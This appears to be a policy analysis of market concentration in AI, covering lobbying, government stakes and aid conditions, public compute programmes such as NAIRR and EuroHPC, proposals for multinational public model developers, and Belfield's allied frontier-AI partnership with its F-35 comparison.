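Washington is willing to confront AI companies it works with. In 2025 the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In June 2026 the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy. But the Google case is about search, and the other two actions are about safety and privacy, so none of them shows that the government would challenge a company's power in the market for AI chips or models.

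### The loop between market power and political power

In a 2017 article, Luigi Zingales describes how these advantages can build on each other. He calls it the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence:

1. A firm with market power earns more than it could under competition.
2. It spends part of the money on political influence.
3. Officials make decisions that protect its market power.
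4. The firm keeps earning the extra money and can buy more influence.

The circle favours large firms because the value of a policy grows with the size of the business. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites an estimate that export controls cost Nvidia $50 billion in sales to China. If half of that would have been profit, spending $6 million on lobbying is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a reversal by more than

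$6 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.024 percent

That is about one chance in 4,000. A small company that stood to gain $50 million from the same decision would need to raise the chance by 12 percentage points to justify spending that much.

Lobbying by the leading AI firms has grown. Nvidia's declared spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), though *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the increased budget at $4.9 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia declared $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the companies use different accounting methods. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft early in the year, more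 than one for every two members of Congress.

Amba Kak of AI Now, quoted by PYMNTS, says the companies lobby for "an affirmative government industrial policy" as much as against regulation. That would fit the argument that state support entrenches the leading firms, but the lobbying spending figures can't confirm it. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a declaration shows which subjects a company discussed, but not which side it took or whether it succeeded. Anthropic's filing, for instance, includes a bill that would move data centres' electricity costs from households to the companies. The companies may also oppose each other, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while an American developer gains if its Chinese rivals can't buy them.

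People move between industry and government. Brennan and colleagues name Jacob Helberg, formerly of the data company Palantir, and the investor David Sacks among the industry figures who took senior posts under Trump. OpenAI hired a former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy. Palantir hired a former Democratic senator in November 2026, days after the Democrats won Congress, according to a news item listed by the AI Now Institute. These moves give companies access, but governments also need people who understand AI, many of whom work in the industry.

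Comparing similar decisions would give better evidence. Suppose two companies apply to export equally powerful chips to the same country. If the one with more political contacts regularly gets its licence in 20 days and the other waits 90, influence is a plausible explanation. Researchers would then have to show that the slower company lost customers because of the delay, since the argument also requires the favour to protect the first company's market power. The H20 reversal has evidence for the second step and some for the third, since it opened a valuable market to Nvidia, but that doesn't show that it made Nvidia harder to challenge.

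### The White House and Nvidia's chief executive

The Nvidia leadership dispute of November 2026 is a dramatic case of political involvement in an AI company. Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*, Nvidia announced the resignation on 12 November, its chairman said on 17 November that the directors didn't intend to bring Huang back, and the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him on 22 November.

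Trump had pushed for Jensen Huang's reinstatement. Vice President JD Vance and two cabinet members helped persuade the board, according to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* (2026), and Trump said of the directors, "I convinced them." Semafor reported that he joined a board meeting by phone, but Trump declined to confirm this. *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged receiving "input from senior levels of the United States government".

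Several facts fit Zingales's account. Huang had advised the White House on AI and was a big donor to Trump's ballroom project. Trump's financial disclosure listed Nvidia holdings worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. The White House says that outside managers run his portfolio with computer models that follow market indexes, and that neither he nor his family can influence it.

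But Nvidia's directors had decided to do without Huang, and Trump talked them out of it, so the government put at least as much pressure on the company as the company put on the government. Huang's reinstatement also didn't give Nvidia a licence or weaken a competitor. It is better evidence that Nvidia has become too strategically important for the White House to leave to its directors. Trump worried about falling share prices and about a Chinese company hiring Huang, and the S&P 500 rose 4.7 percent on the day Huang returned.

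Political favour may also harm Nvidia. Senior members of both parties criticised the decision, and the Republican Senate leader promised strong export controls, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). The Democrats plan to investigate once they take control of Congress in January.

### Can an owner also be the referee?

A government decides which mergers to block, which chips companies may export and which imports to tax. If it owns part of one of the competing companies, these decisions also change the value of its stake. Cato approvingly quotes three Democratic lawmakers, who warn that by favouring selected companies "the government may undermine broader market competition" and slow the development of alternatives.

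Suppose the government owns 10 percent of a chipmaker and is considering a tariff on imported chips. The tariff would add $20 billion to the chipmaker's value and cost its customers and rivals $30 billion. The country would lose $10 billion overall, but the government's shares would gain $2 billion. Owning shares in one company gives the government a reason to prefer that company to others, whereas corporate tax gives it an interest in the profits of every company at the same rate.

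The same conflict can arise even when the government owns no shares. The administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which the government would receive only if it allows the exports. Officials are supposed to judge these sales by their risk to national security, but anyone who wants to stop them must now also justify giving up the money. The Huang affair raised a similar problem, because officials assured Nvidia's board that Huang posed no security risk while federal investigators were still examining the matter.

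A government could also treat a company it holds a stake in too harshly. Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told Semafor that the stakes in the AI supply chain could be "an important point of leverage" for a president who wants to regulate the industry. Cato quotes this as a warning. A company under such pressure may change its behaviour to please the president, even when no law requires it to.

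Several former Biden officials would move the shares into a formal investment fund, in one version accountable to Congress. That would separate the officials who manage the shares from those who regulate the market. Cato fears that a fund would also make state ownership permanent. The separation would probably help with routine decisions, but it wouldn't have stopped Trump from lobbying Nvidia's directors, since he didn't rely on government shares.

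Some opposition comes from inside the administration. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that he hoped the government would not take stakes in the major AI companies. BOL News reports that he also opposes stronger regulation, partly because he thinks fear about AI could lead to decisions that benefit established companies.

### Conditions or withdrawal

The two groups could agree to cancel much of the existing support. The AI Now Institute wants to roll back federal subsidies for data centres, and a free-market critic would be unlikely to object. They disagree about what should happen next. Cato wants the government out of corporate ownership, while Chen writes that the aim should be "not to retreat from state power, but to redirect it". The Roosevelt Institute's *How to Keep Big Tech from Deciding Our AI Futures* even supports public equity stakes in AI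 companies, because they would give the public both money and some say in how AI develops. In Cato's view, such stakes would make the problem worse.

The competition critics also reject the idea that a country needs a few giant companies to stay ahead. Glickman, Kak and Myers West argue that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a nation competitive. The Open Markets Institute (2025) proposed an alternative AI Action Plan in which a fairer market would itself strengthen national security. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends more competition among compute providers and open distribution channels for AI.

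When governments do give aid, they could attach conditions to deal with particular kinds of entrenchment:

| Condition | What the company or agency must do | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Additionality | Show that the project would not go ahead without the aid | Paying leaders for what they would build anyway |
| Open access | Rent part of the subsidised capacity to outsiders on published terms | One customer reserving everything |
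| Interoperability | Make credits and software work with several suppliers | Tying researchers to one platform |
| Disclosure | Publish the terms of aid and the financial ties between the companies | Hidden favours and circular deals |

Marciniak includes additionality among the tests for public support and recommends interoperability, and AI Now asks for more transparency about circular investment. An open-access duty is harder to design. Suppose a subsidised data centre has 100,000 GPUs and must rent 20,000 of them to outsiders. If the owner can charge any price, the duty achieves nothing. If the rules set the price at $2 an hour when the owner could earn $3, the duty costs the owner about $175 million a year:

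20,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $1 ≈ $175 million

The owner will accept the condition only if the aid is worth more than what the owner gives up by accepting it. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* argues that the Biden administration's social and environmental conditions delayed or discouraged the investment they were attached to. That is a good reason to keep conditions few and tie them to competition. If a company would build without help, the public loses nothing when the conditions deter it from applying.

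### Aid to challengers

Much American aid goes to companies that are not leaders. Intel, one recipient, trails TSMC in advanced manufacturing. The Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a small mining company trying to produce rare-earth magnets in a market that China dominates. If the aid works, buyers will have more suppliers to choose from, so state support does not always entrench the leaders.

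But government support that helps a company challenge foreign leaders can also hurt its competitors at home. If the government backs one rare-earth producer, investors may avoid other American producers, or companies developing magnets that need no rare earths. The three lawmakers had this in mind when they mentioned "mineral or material substitutions". A government can reduce this risk by offering the same purchase guarantee to every producer that meets a standard, instead of buying shares in one.

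Withdrawing state support would leave the existing concentration in place. TSMC would still dominate advanced packaging and the hyperscalers would still have more cash than anyone else, while a new refinery or chip plant might lose its only source of affordable finance. Open Markets' complaint about Google's and Amazon's chips also concerns a private business decision, which ending subsidies would not change. Open Markets seems to propose separating chip design from cloud services, but the present arrangement is less closed than its newsletter implies, since Google already rents computing to rival developers.

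*Chipping In* (Schwanen, 2026), a study for Canada's C.D. Howe Institute, finds that competition in AI remains dynamic and attributes this partly to government initiatives that widen access to computing. Free-market critics can reply that new competitors will appear without the government's help, but a government that withdrew completely would also end these initiatives.

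## The case for publicly owned compute and models

Conditions on aid leave the machines and models privately owned. Some critics of concentration want the public to own part of the supply chain, so that researchers, startups and ministries can build AI even when no large firm will sell them access on reasonable terms. Owning shares in AI companies would give the public a claim on profits but no computing time.

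People use "public AI" for three proposals that differ enormously in cost:

- **Shared research compute.** A government provides computing time and allocates it to researchers by public rules.
- **A public model.** A public body trains a model and lets anyone use it.
- **A multinational developer.** Several middle-sized states jointly own an organisation that competes with companies such as OpenAI.

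### The Vanderbilt proposal and its critic

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) make the broadest American proposal in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. They want the US government to build data centres, run its own cloud, organise public data for training, and hire specialists to develop models. Private companies would still operate, under rules like those for public utilities. For example, a cloud provider would have to serve all customers on equal terms, and the law could bar it from also developing models.

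Advocates of publicly owned compute and models worry mainly about the government depending on private suppliers. They point to Elon Musk, who withheld his Starlink satellite service to stop a Ukrainian attack, and ask whether one person should be able to undermine American policy in a war. A government with its own AI capacity would have an alternative if a supplier refused to serve it.

Sitaraman and Pascal also expect this capacity to improve the government's bargaining position, even if it never sells anything commercially. Suppose only one company offers a service worth $200 million a year to an agency. The company can charge almost that much. If the agency could do the work itself for $90 million, it would refuse to pay more than that, and would save up to $110 million a year without building anything. But the threat is believable only if the government keeps the staff and machines to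 carry it out. If keeping them ready costs $120 million a year, one agency would lose money, though several agencies sharing them might not.

Lockwood (2024) argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that staffing is the weak point of public AI. Glenn Lockwood works in AI infrastructure and was previously a contractor in government supercomputing. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he replies that AI specialists aren't affordable by ordinary public standards. To compete with industry, the government would have to pay some of them more than the president earns. Even then, he argues, slow decisions and weak management would drive good people away.

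Lockwood also asks what happens to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, leaving 24,000 GPUs idle for ten days would waste about $9 million of computing. Supporters say public AI would complement private AI, but he finds this "very hard to distinguish from 'compete against, poorly'". He thinks developing frontier models in parallel with industry is too expensive even for a government.

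Lockwood prefers the arrangement that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) already use for supercomputers. The government pays for a national facility, a contractor such as UT-Battelle at Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs it, and companies such as IBM or HPE build the machine. A contractor can pay more flexibly than a government agency, and Lockwood's own employer kept paying him during a budget lapse. These are good reasons not to bring everything in-house, but the arrangement also shows that governments can provide large computers for public purposes. Lockwood also doubted that monopolies would form in an industry with no clear path to profit. That doubt was more reasonable in 2024 than it is now, given how fast the leading developers' revenue has grown.

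### What governments already provide

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and educators free computing, data and access to models. It began as a two-year pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). The foundation counts over 800 research projects so far and more than 25 private-sector partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI.

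In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with a partner in Texas. In *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, Bruch (2026) says the centre will coordinate suppliers, run a single portal and train users. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that the award excludes infrastructure purchases, so NAIRR will still depend on computers that other agencies, universities and companies provide.

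The EU owns more hardware. Its supercomputing body, EuroHPC, supports a network of "AI factories", public supercomputing centres meant for researchers, startups and small firms. Abecassis and colleagues list the supercomputers JUPITER in Germany, which is already running, and Alice Recoque in France, which was due in 2026. The EU also plans five much larger "gigafactories" with private partners, and these partners will presumably want paying customers.

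| Programme | Public money | Chips | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $35 million over five years, for operations only | Equivalent to about 5,000 H100s at its start | Moving from pilot to permanent programme |
| JUPITER | Part of the EU's €20 billion or more | 24,000 | Running |
| EU gigafactories | Part of the same €20 billion or more | Over 100,000 each | Planned; the Oxford memo expected them by 2027 |

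Britain has Isambard-AI, a public research supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government's AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 is worth £1.1 billion and its Sovereign AI Fund is worth £500 million. Together they total roughly $2 billion, equal to three to four days of Amazon's forecast capital spending for 2026. The money will widen access to compute only to the extent that it pays for machines outsiders can use, rather than for chip development or shares in companies.

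### How far the public machines go

OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1,743,000 H100s at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If each of JUPITER's chips counts as one H100, the ratio is

1,743,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 73

One company therefore had about 73 times the computing capacity of one of Europe's largest public machines. It had about 350 times NAIRR's initial capacity, which CSET estimated at roughly 5,000 H100s. The second figure somewhat exaggerates the gap because NAIRR has gained partners since 2024, but the additions are small by industry standards. For example, NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park would contribute one million H100-hours. That is equivalent to running 114 chips for a year, or OpenAI's machines for about 34 minutes.

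What researchers can do with such an allocation depends on the size of the model. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a small language model with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10²²

CSET's figures imply that each H100 has a peak speed of about 750 trillion calculations per second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, it would take about six days on 256 H100s, and Voltage Park's gift would cover roughly 25 such runs. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* recommends the resource for jobs needing hundreds of GPUs, so work of this size is realistic. The *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), which covers supercomputing at universities and national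 laboratories, classes any installation with more than 100 GPUs as large.

Training a frontier model is another matter. The final run for xAI's Grok-4 cost an estimated $480 million. At $1.50 an hour, that corresponds to 320 million GPU-hours:

| Machines | Time to use 320 million H100-hours |
|---|---|
| NAIRR's initial capacity | 7.3 years |
| JUPITER | 18 months |
| OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 8 days |

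These times are rough because the hourly price is uncertain, and they assume nobody else uses the machine. They also leave out the experiments that precede a final run.

Today's public machines are therefore large enough to test existing models, repeat published experiments, adapt open-weight models and train small ones. They can't support a programme that keeps pace with the frontier, or serve a model to many millions of people. This limit doesn't make NAIRR a failure, because a university team checking a company's safety claims needs a few hundred GPUs and access to the model far more than a hundred thousand GPUs.

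### A public model open to everybody

A trained model is a non-rival good, meaning one person's copy doesn't leave less for anyone else. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and gives 2 million users a benefit of $400 each, or $800 million in total. A company that could collect only a quarter of that benefit would take in $200 million, so it wouldn't build the model. If the government built it, the public would still gain $300 million after the training cost.

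Free models already exist, though. If an open-weight model from a private developer provides the same users with $350 of value each, the public model adds only $50 each, or $100 million in total, which is less than it costs. The case for a public model therefore depends on what existing open models lack or might lose.

Abecassis and colleagues identify two weaknesses in relying on companies' open models. A developer can restrict the use of its models, as Meta does by prohibiting most military applications of Llama. Governments may also stop companies from releasing more capable models that could help somebody build a weapon. A public model with published training data would also let researchers study how the data affected its behaviour, which they can't do with parameters alone. But a public body could hardly publish a model that was too dangerous for a company to release. The security argument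 is therefore stronger for a model that governments control than for one that everybody can download.

Several states have already funded language models, including Sweden's GPT-SW3, Singapore's SEA-LION and Spain's Salamandra. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argues that most publicly funded models go unused. National laboratories have powerful supercomputers, but they lack risk capital and product skills, and they worry more than companies do about copyright claims. A $30 million budget for a model is also very small compared with what frontier developers spend.

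Governments could start with multilingual voice data, which is cheaper and which private developers undersupply. The Economic Security Project highlights a Mozilla paper that suggests expanding access to it. A good collection of speech in a minor language could improve any model trained on it, public or private, and wouldn't become outdated in a year.

### A developer owned by several states

The third proposal is the only one that aims at the frontier. It starts from the fact that training a model costs a country of 5 million people as much as a country of 300 million. Only the cost of running the model grows with the number of users. If ten countries equally split the $20.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading compute cluster of 2028, each would pay about $2.1 billion.

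Tan and colleagues propose one version of this idea, a "Public AI Company" modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. The Oxford *Blueprint* proposes another, a research and development partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have serious AI capabilities but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone.

| | *Airbus for AI* | Oxford *Blueprint* |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the UK and others | Bridge powers, without a membership list |
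| Budget | $150,000 of GPU time for a first product; no full budget | No total; projects $6.6 billion for the leading training run of 2028 |
| Compute | Members' existing and planned public machines | JUPITER, Alice Recoque and the gigafactories, followed by much more investment |
| Governance | A central company for shared models and products; national organisations adapt and run them | A few core sites, with state oversight and independent management |

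In the Airbus version, each country contributes a national organisation, which could be a company such as Mistral or a public laboratory such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The central company trains the base models and offers customers a single interface. The national organisations adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres.

Tan and colleagues say that ten people could produce a first product in three months with 100,000 GPU-hours. That is about 46 GPUs running continuously, enough to adapt an existing open model and see whether anybody wants it. This would provide little evidence about whether governments would later pay for a frontier model. Tan and colleagues propose beginning with two laboratories, growing to about four, and shutting the company down in an orderly way if it misses its milestones.

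The *Blueprint* has a stronger case on computing. A single gigafactory with 100,000 chips, each as powerful as two H100s, could do Grok-4's final training run in about 67 days. On the memo's trend, the leading run in 2028 would cost about 14 times as much. At the same price per unit of computing, that run would take one gigafactory two and a half years, or all five gigafactories six months if they could work as one machine. Pooling them would make one frontier-sized run possible, but it would use almost all of the capacity that European researchers and companies also want.

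Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership needn't match American spending. Its members could share the expensive first stage of training, then concentrate on better algorithms and on reliable models for fields such as public services, where customers care about control of their data. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came fairly close to the frontier for less. Their argument is plausible if the partnership accepts being some months behind. But OpenAI's compute budget of about $50 billion for 2026 is roughly twice the EU's total multiyear commitment to its AI factories and gigafactories.

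The evidence on talent is also weaker than it looks. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A French researcher who has spent twenty years in California would count towards the 87, so the figure doesn't show that those working abroad would return for a public salary.

Governance could be harder than finding money or people. Tan and colleagues warn of political interference and mention Gaia-X, a European cloud project that suffered from infighting. They oppose permanent national quotas so that work can go to whichever member does it best. But a parliament that pays $2 billion will expect jobs and machines at home, and spreading a cluster across ten countries slows training. The *Blueprint* proposes having fewer core sites than members and giving each member licensing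 rights in proportion to its contribution. Countries without a site would have to accept access to models instead of factories and jobs.

The developer also needs income. Tan and colleagues suggest that a member could treat its national organisation as a public utility, which recovers the cost of its equipment and earns a regulated return on it. For a $3 billion asset and an 8 percent return, the first year's charge to users would be

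Dam written off over 30 years: $100 million + $240 million = $340 million

Chips written off over three years: $1,000 million + $240 million = $1,240 million

Computing users would pay nearly four times as much in the first year because chips become outdated so quickly. An AI utility would also find it harder than a water company to keep its customers, because its customers could switch to a foreign model overnight. Even in France, Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent of the market in 2025.

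Tan and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that speculative money for frontier training was tapering off, which would leave room for a public competitor. That money has grown instead. A multinational developer would now face rivals with much larger budgets, but the growth has also made dependence on those rivals a more serious worry for the countries involved.

### Who supplies the public supplier?

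Public compute widens access downstream, but the public body usually buys its chips or cloud services from the firms that already lead upstream. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society criticised NAIRR on these grounds in 2021, while a federal task force was still designing it. They argued that building it on commercial cloud services would direct public money to the largest technology companies and make researchers more dependent on them. They also doubted that wider access to the same infrastructure would democratise AI.

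Sitaraman and Pascal accept much of this. They call NAIRR "not truly public" because it relies on dominant AI firms to contribute resources. A company can let its contribution lapse, while a government-owned computer stays available until it wears out. Donations are also good marketing, and NVIDIA publishes an account of NAIRR research that credits its infrastructure alongside the public programme.

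Public ownership removes the risk that donations will be withdrawn, but it doesn't change who makes the chips. Filling five gigafactories would take 500,000 chips, which would cost $17.5 billion at an assumed $35,000 each. If Europe bought in the same proportions as the rest of the world, about $15 billion of that would go to the leading designer. The purchase would strengthen that designer only slightly, since a million H100-equivalents is about 5 percent of what chipmakers had sold worldwide by late 2025. Training a generation of European engineers on one company's software could have a more lasting effect.

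Supporters have three replies:

1. **Mixed suppliers.** NAIRR already offers chips from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq, which gives smaller designers users they might not otherwise reach.
2. **Open software.** Lockwood points out that much of the industry's software is open, including PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for building models that a neutral foundation manages. Researchers who write for PyTorch can usually move to another chip more easily than those who write directly for CUDA.
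3. **Domestic chips.** Abecassis and colleagues concede that their plan assumes continued access to American hardware, and that reducing this dependence would need separate investment in chipmaking.

The mix of suppliers helps most in chip design and much less in manufacturing because, as Lockwood notes, competing chip designers all depend on TSMC. Open software also has limits, since a program may run slowly on a rival's chip until somebody tunes it. A public buyer could pay for that tuning and publish the result, which would help every later customer who wanted to switch chips.

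Buying domestic chips would extend public support further up the supply chain, but would leave less computing for the researchers public compute is meant to serve. If a government has $1 billion for a research machine and domestic chips do 40 percent less work for the same price, buying only domestic chips would give researchers 40 percent less computing. Spending a tenth of the budget on them would reduce computing by 4 percent, and would still give a new chip designer a $100 million order and demanding users who will report faults in its chips.

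## The case for a single frontier project run by allied governments and companies

A developer owned by middle-sized states would have to buy American chips and compete with much richer American companies. Both problems would shrink if the United States and those companies joined the project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes such a project, a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI". Its members would pool money to build shared clusters and would eventually carry out most of the largest training runs together.

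The governments would be liberal democracies: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European countries such as the Netherlands and France. The companies could include Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike the Pax Silica signatories, this group covers both advanced packaging and leading-edge lithography.

People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Particle accelerators outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, so states paid for them jointly and decided on each larger machine separately. Belfield accepts that part of the comparison. But CERN does science with little military use and has included geopolitical rivals. He thinks the risk of espionage would make a joint American and Chinese AI project neither feasible nor desirable,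 so he prefers a military project, the F-35 fighter aircraft, as the model.

### Chips as the reason to join

Access to advanced chips is the main incentive. Under a separate agreement that Belfield also proposes, a state could import the best chips only if it regulated frontier AI and accepted international monitoring. Signing that agreement might be a condition of joining the project, which would then grow in five phases:

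1. Agreement on a pilot. Governments settle the funding, the private partners and the site. They order the next generation of chips in advance, because other buyers will already have reserved the current one.
2. The pilot. The partners build a cluster, train a frontier model and assess its risks throughout. Member countries use the model through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country receive a copy.
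3. Gradual scaling. If the pilot works, the partners buy the next generation of chips and build a larger cluster. They would face this decision every one to two years.
4. Folding in the remaining projects. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private developers join it, train smaller models or adapt the ones it produces.
5. Agreements with adversaries. China stays outside, but the partnership could share some test results with it or admit inspectors.

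The fourth phase turns a large project into something close to a monopoly. Belfield stresses that nobody would ban private frontier training, but the effect on a developer outside the partnership could be much the same as a ban. If each generation of chips doubles the computation a dollar buys, a rival limited to the previous generation pays twice as much for the same training run.

### Who can pay for the clusters

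The cost argument rests on the assumption that more compute will keep producing better models. Belfield concedes that his plan would be much less attractive if this stopped being true, or if developers learned to train efficiently on scattered machines. He projects costs by model generation, using "GPT" numbers as labels for steps in scale and not for OpenAI's actual products:

| Generation and training date | Chips in the cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost of the cluster | Cost of the training run |
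|---|---|---|---|
| "GPT-5", about 2025 | 100,000 | $1–10 billion | $100 million–1 billion |
| "GPT-6", about 2028 | 1 million | $10–100 billion | $1–10 billion |
| "GPT-7", about 2030 | 10–30 million | $100 billion–1 trillion | $10–100 billion |
| "GPT-8", after 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | $100 billion–1 trillion |

The first row has held up, since the $480 million estimate for training Grok-4 in 2025 falls inside its range. Stargate's announced costs allow a rough check on the third row. Belfield expects the 2030 cluster to need about 5 gigawatts, and Stargate's target works out to $50 billion per gigawatt:

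5 × $50 billion = $250 billion

In 2024 Belfield thought the largest companies might just manage a sum of this size, but would be "betting the company". Amazon alone now forecasts $220 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. A $250 billion cluster built over three years would cost about $83 billion a year, or 38 percent of that forecast. This would still strain Amazon, which is already spending more cash than its business generates and needs most of its capacity for customers. No company has yet built on this scale at one site. Amazon's Project Rainier campus held about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a twentieth of the number in the smallest "GPT-7" cluster.

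Belfield was right that only a handful of giant companies and their partners could stay at the frontier, but he underestimated how much they would spend. Governments would now be indispensable only for something like the last row of his table, a trillion-dollar cluster that would cost $333 billion a year for three years. Belfield wants willing partners that can profit from the project, partly because buying the companies outright would cost trillions. But a company that can finance its own cluster has less reason to share control of one, so the companies' spending also weakens the governments' bargaining position.

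### Seven properties and one condition

The argument for the partnership doesn't depend only on cost. Belfield compares it with a private project and with a purely national one, and ranks the three from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| Property | Ranked 1 | Ranked 2 | Ranked 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
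| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
| Not prone to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Secure | National | Allied | Private |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

He uses "legitimate" to mean that people widely accept the process as fair and that it spreads the benefits broadly. "Non-adversarial" means free of harmful racing, and "peaceful" means unlikely to provoke instability or war. The allied project ranks first on five properties, second on security and last on feasibility.

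These rankings are one researcher's judgements and don't weight the properties, and Belfield says he wants to contribute to the debate rather than settle it. The ranks add up to 10 for the allied project and 16 for each alternative (lower is better), but they don't show the size of the differences. The table would look the same whether the allied project was slightly safer than a private one or vastly safer. Some properties also overlap, since a foreign government that feels threatened makes a project both less "non-adversarial" and less "peaceful".

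Feasibility differs from the other six properties because a project that never happens can't be safe or legitimate. If feasibility counted four times as much as each other property, the allied and private projects would tie at 19. Treating it as a requirement changes the result more. If the allied project fails that requirement, only the private and national projects remain, and the table doesn't favor either, since each beats the other on three of the other six properties.

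A better calculation would multiply the value of success by its probability. Say that a working allied project is worth 10 points, well-regulated private development 6, and a failed attempt at an allied project 4, because it wastes money and delays regulation. With a probability p of success, attempting the allied project is worth

10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

The expected value is above 6 only if p, the probability of success, is above one-third. Belfield's phases make an attempt more likely to be worthwhile, because governments can stop after the pilot. If stopping early raises the value of failure from 4 points to 5, the required probability falls to one-fifth.

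### What the F-35 shows about joint projects

The F-35 is a more useful precedent than CERN because it involves military secrets, a lead contractor (Lockheed Martin) and an unequal group of allies. There are three tiers of partners. Those in higher tiers pay more and get more of the technology, better chances to bid for subcontracts and earlier access to aircraft. Nineteen governments have agreed to buy the plane, and seven of them share the development cost with the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024).

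Belfield puts the programme's "initial R&D cost" at $400 billion and compares it with the cost of building and running a data centre for the 2030 training run. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gives figures that don't fit his description. These come from GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) and are not adjusted for inflation:

| Cost estimate | 2001 | 2012 | 2023 |
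|---|---|---|---|
| Development | $34.4 billion | $55.2 billion | $87.4 billion |
| Buying the aircraft | $196.6 billion | $335.7 billion | $393.8 billion |
| Total acquisition, with military construction | $233.0 billion | $395.7 billion | $485.2 billion |

The $400 billion figure matches the 2012 estimate for the whole acquisition, most of which is for buying aircraft. Development costs have always been far lower. Belfield is right that lifetime costs run into the trillions, since GAO puts acquisition and upkeep together at over $2 trillion.

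The correction matters because the F-35 money is spent much more slowly than a cluster would require. The Pentagon plans to keep buying F-35s until the mid-2040s. Spread over the 44 years from 2001 to 2045, $485 billion is about $11 billion a year. A $400 billion cluster finished in four years would cost $100 billion a year, and its chips would be outdated soon afterwards. Allied governments have shared a total cost of that size on the F-35, but the program isn't evidence that they could pay it in four years.

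Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for overruns. Its estimated development cost has grown by a factor of 2.5, partly because the Pentagon added upgrades, and the original development work finished more than a decade late. All 110 aircraft that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. GAO blames much of the delay on a package of new computing hardware and software. An eight-month delay matters more for a computing cluster, which loses much of its lead in that time, than for a fighter that will be in service for decades.

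Sharing costs among governments also causes delays. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) counts nearly 100 rules for dividing costs among the participants, and any departure from a rule needs the consent of every government it affects. Officials told GAO that these arrangements limit their flexibility to change the programme. An AI partnership would have to renegotiate more often, since each new cluster would be a new investment with different costs and benefits.

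### From four projects to one

The central objection is that the plan concentrates power further. Belfield concedes this, writing that the fourth phase would take the frontier "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". If the four were equally large, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would rise from 2,500 to its maximum of 10,000. He answers that rising costs are already concentrating frontier AI, and that the gains in safety and legitimacy may be worth the added concentration.

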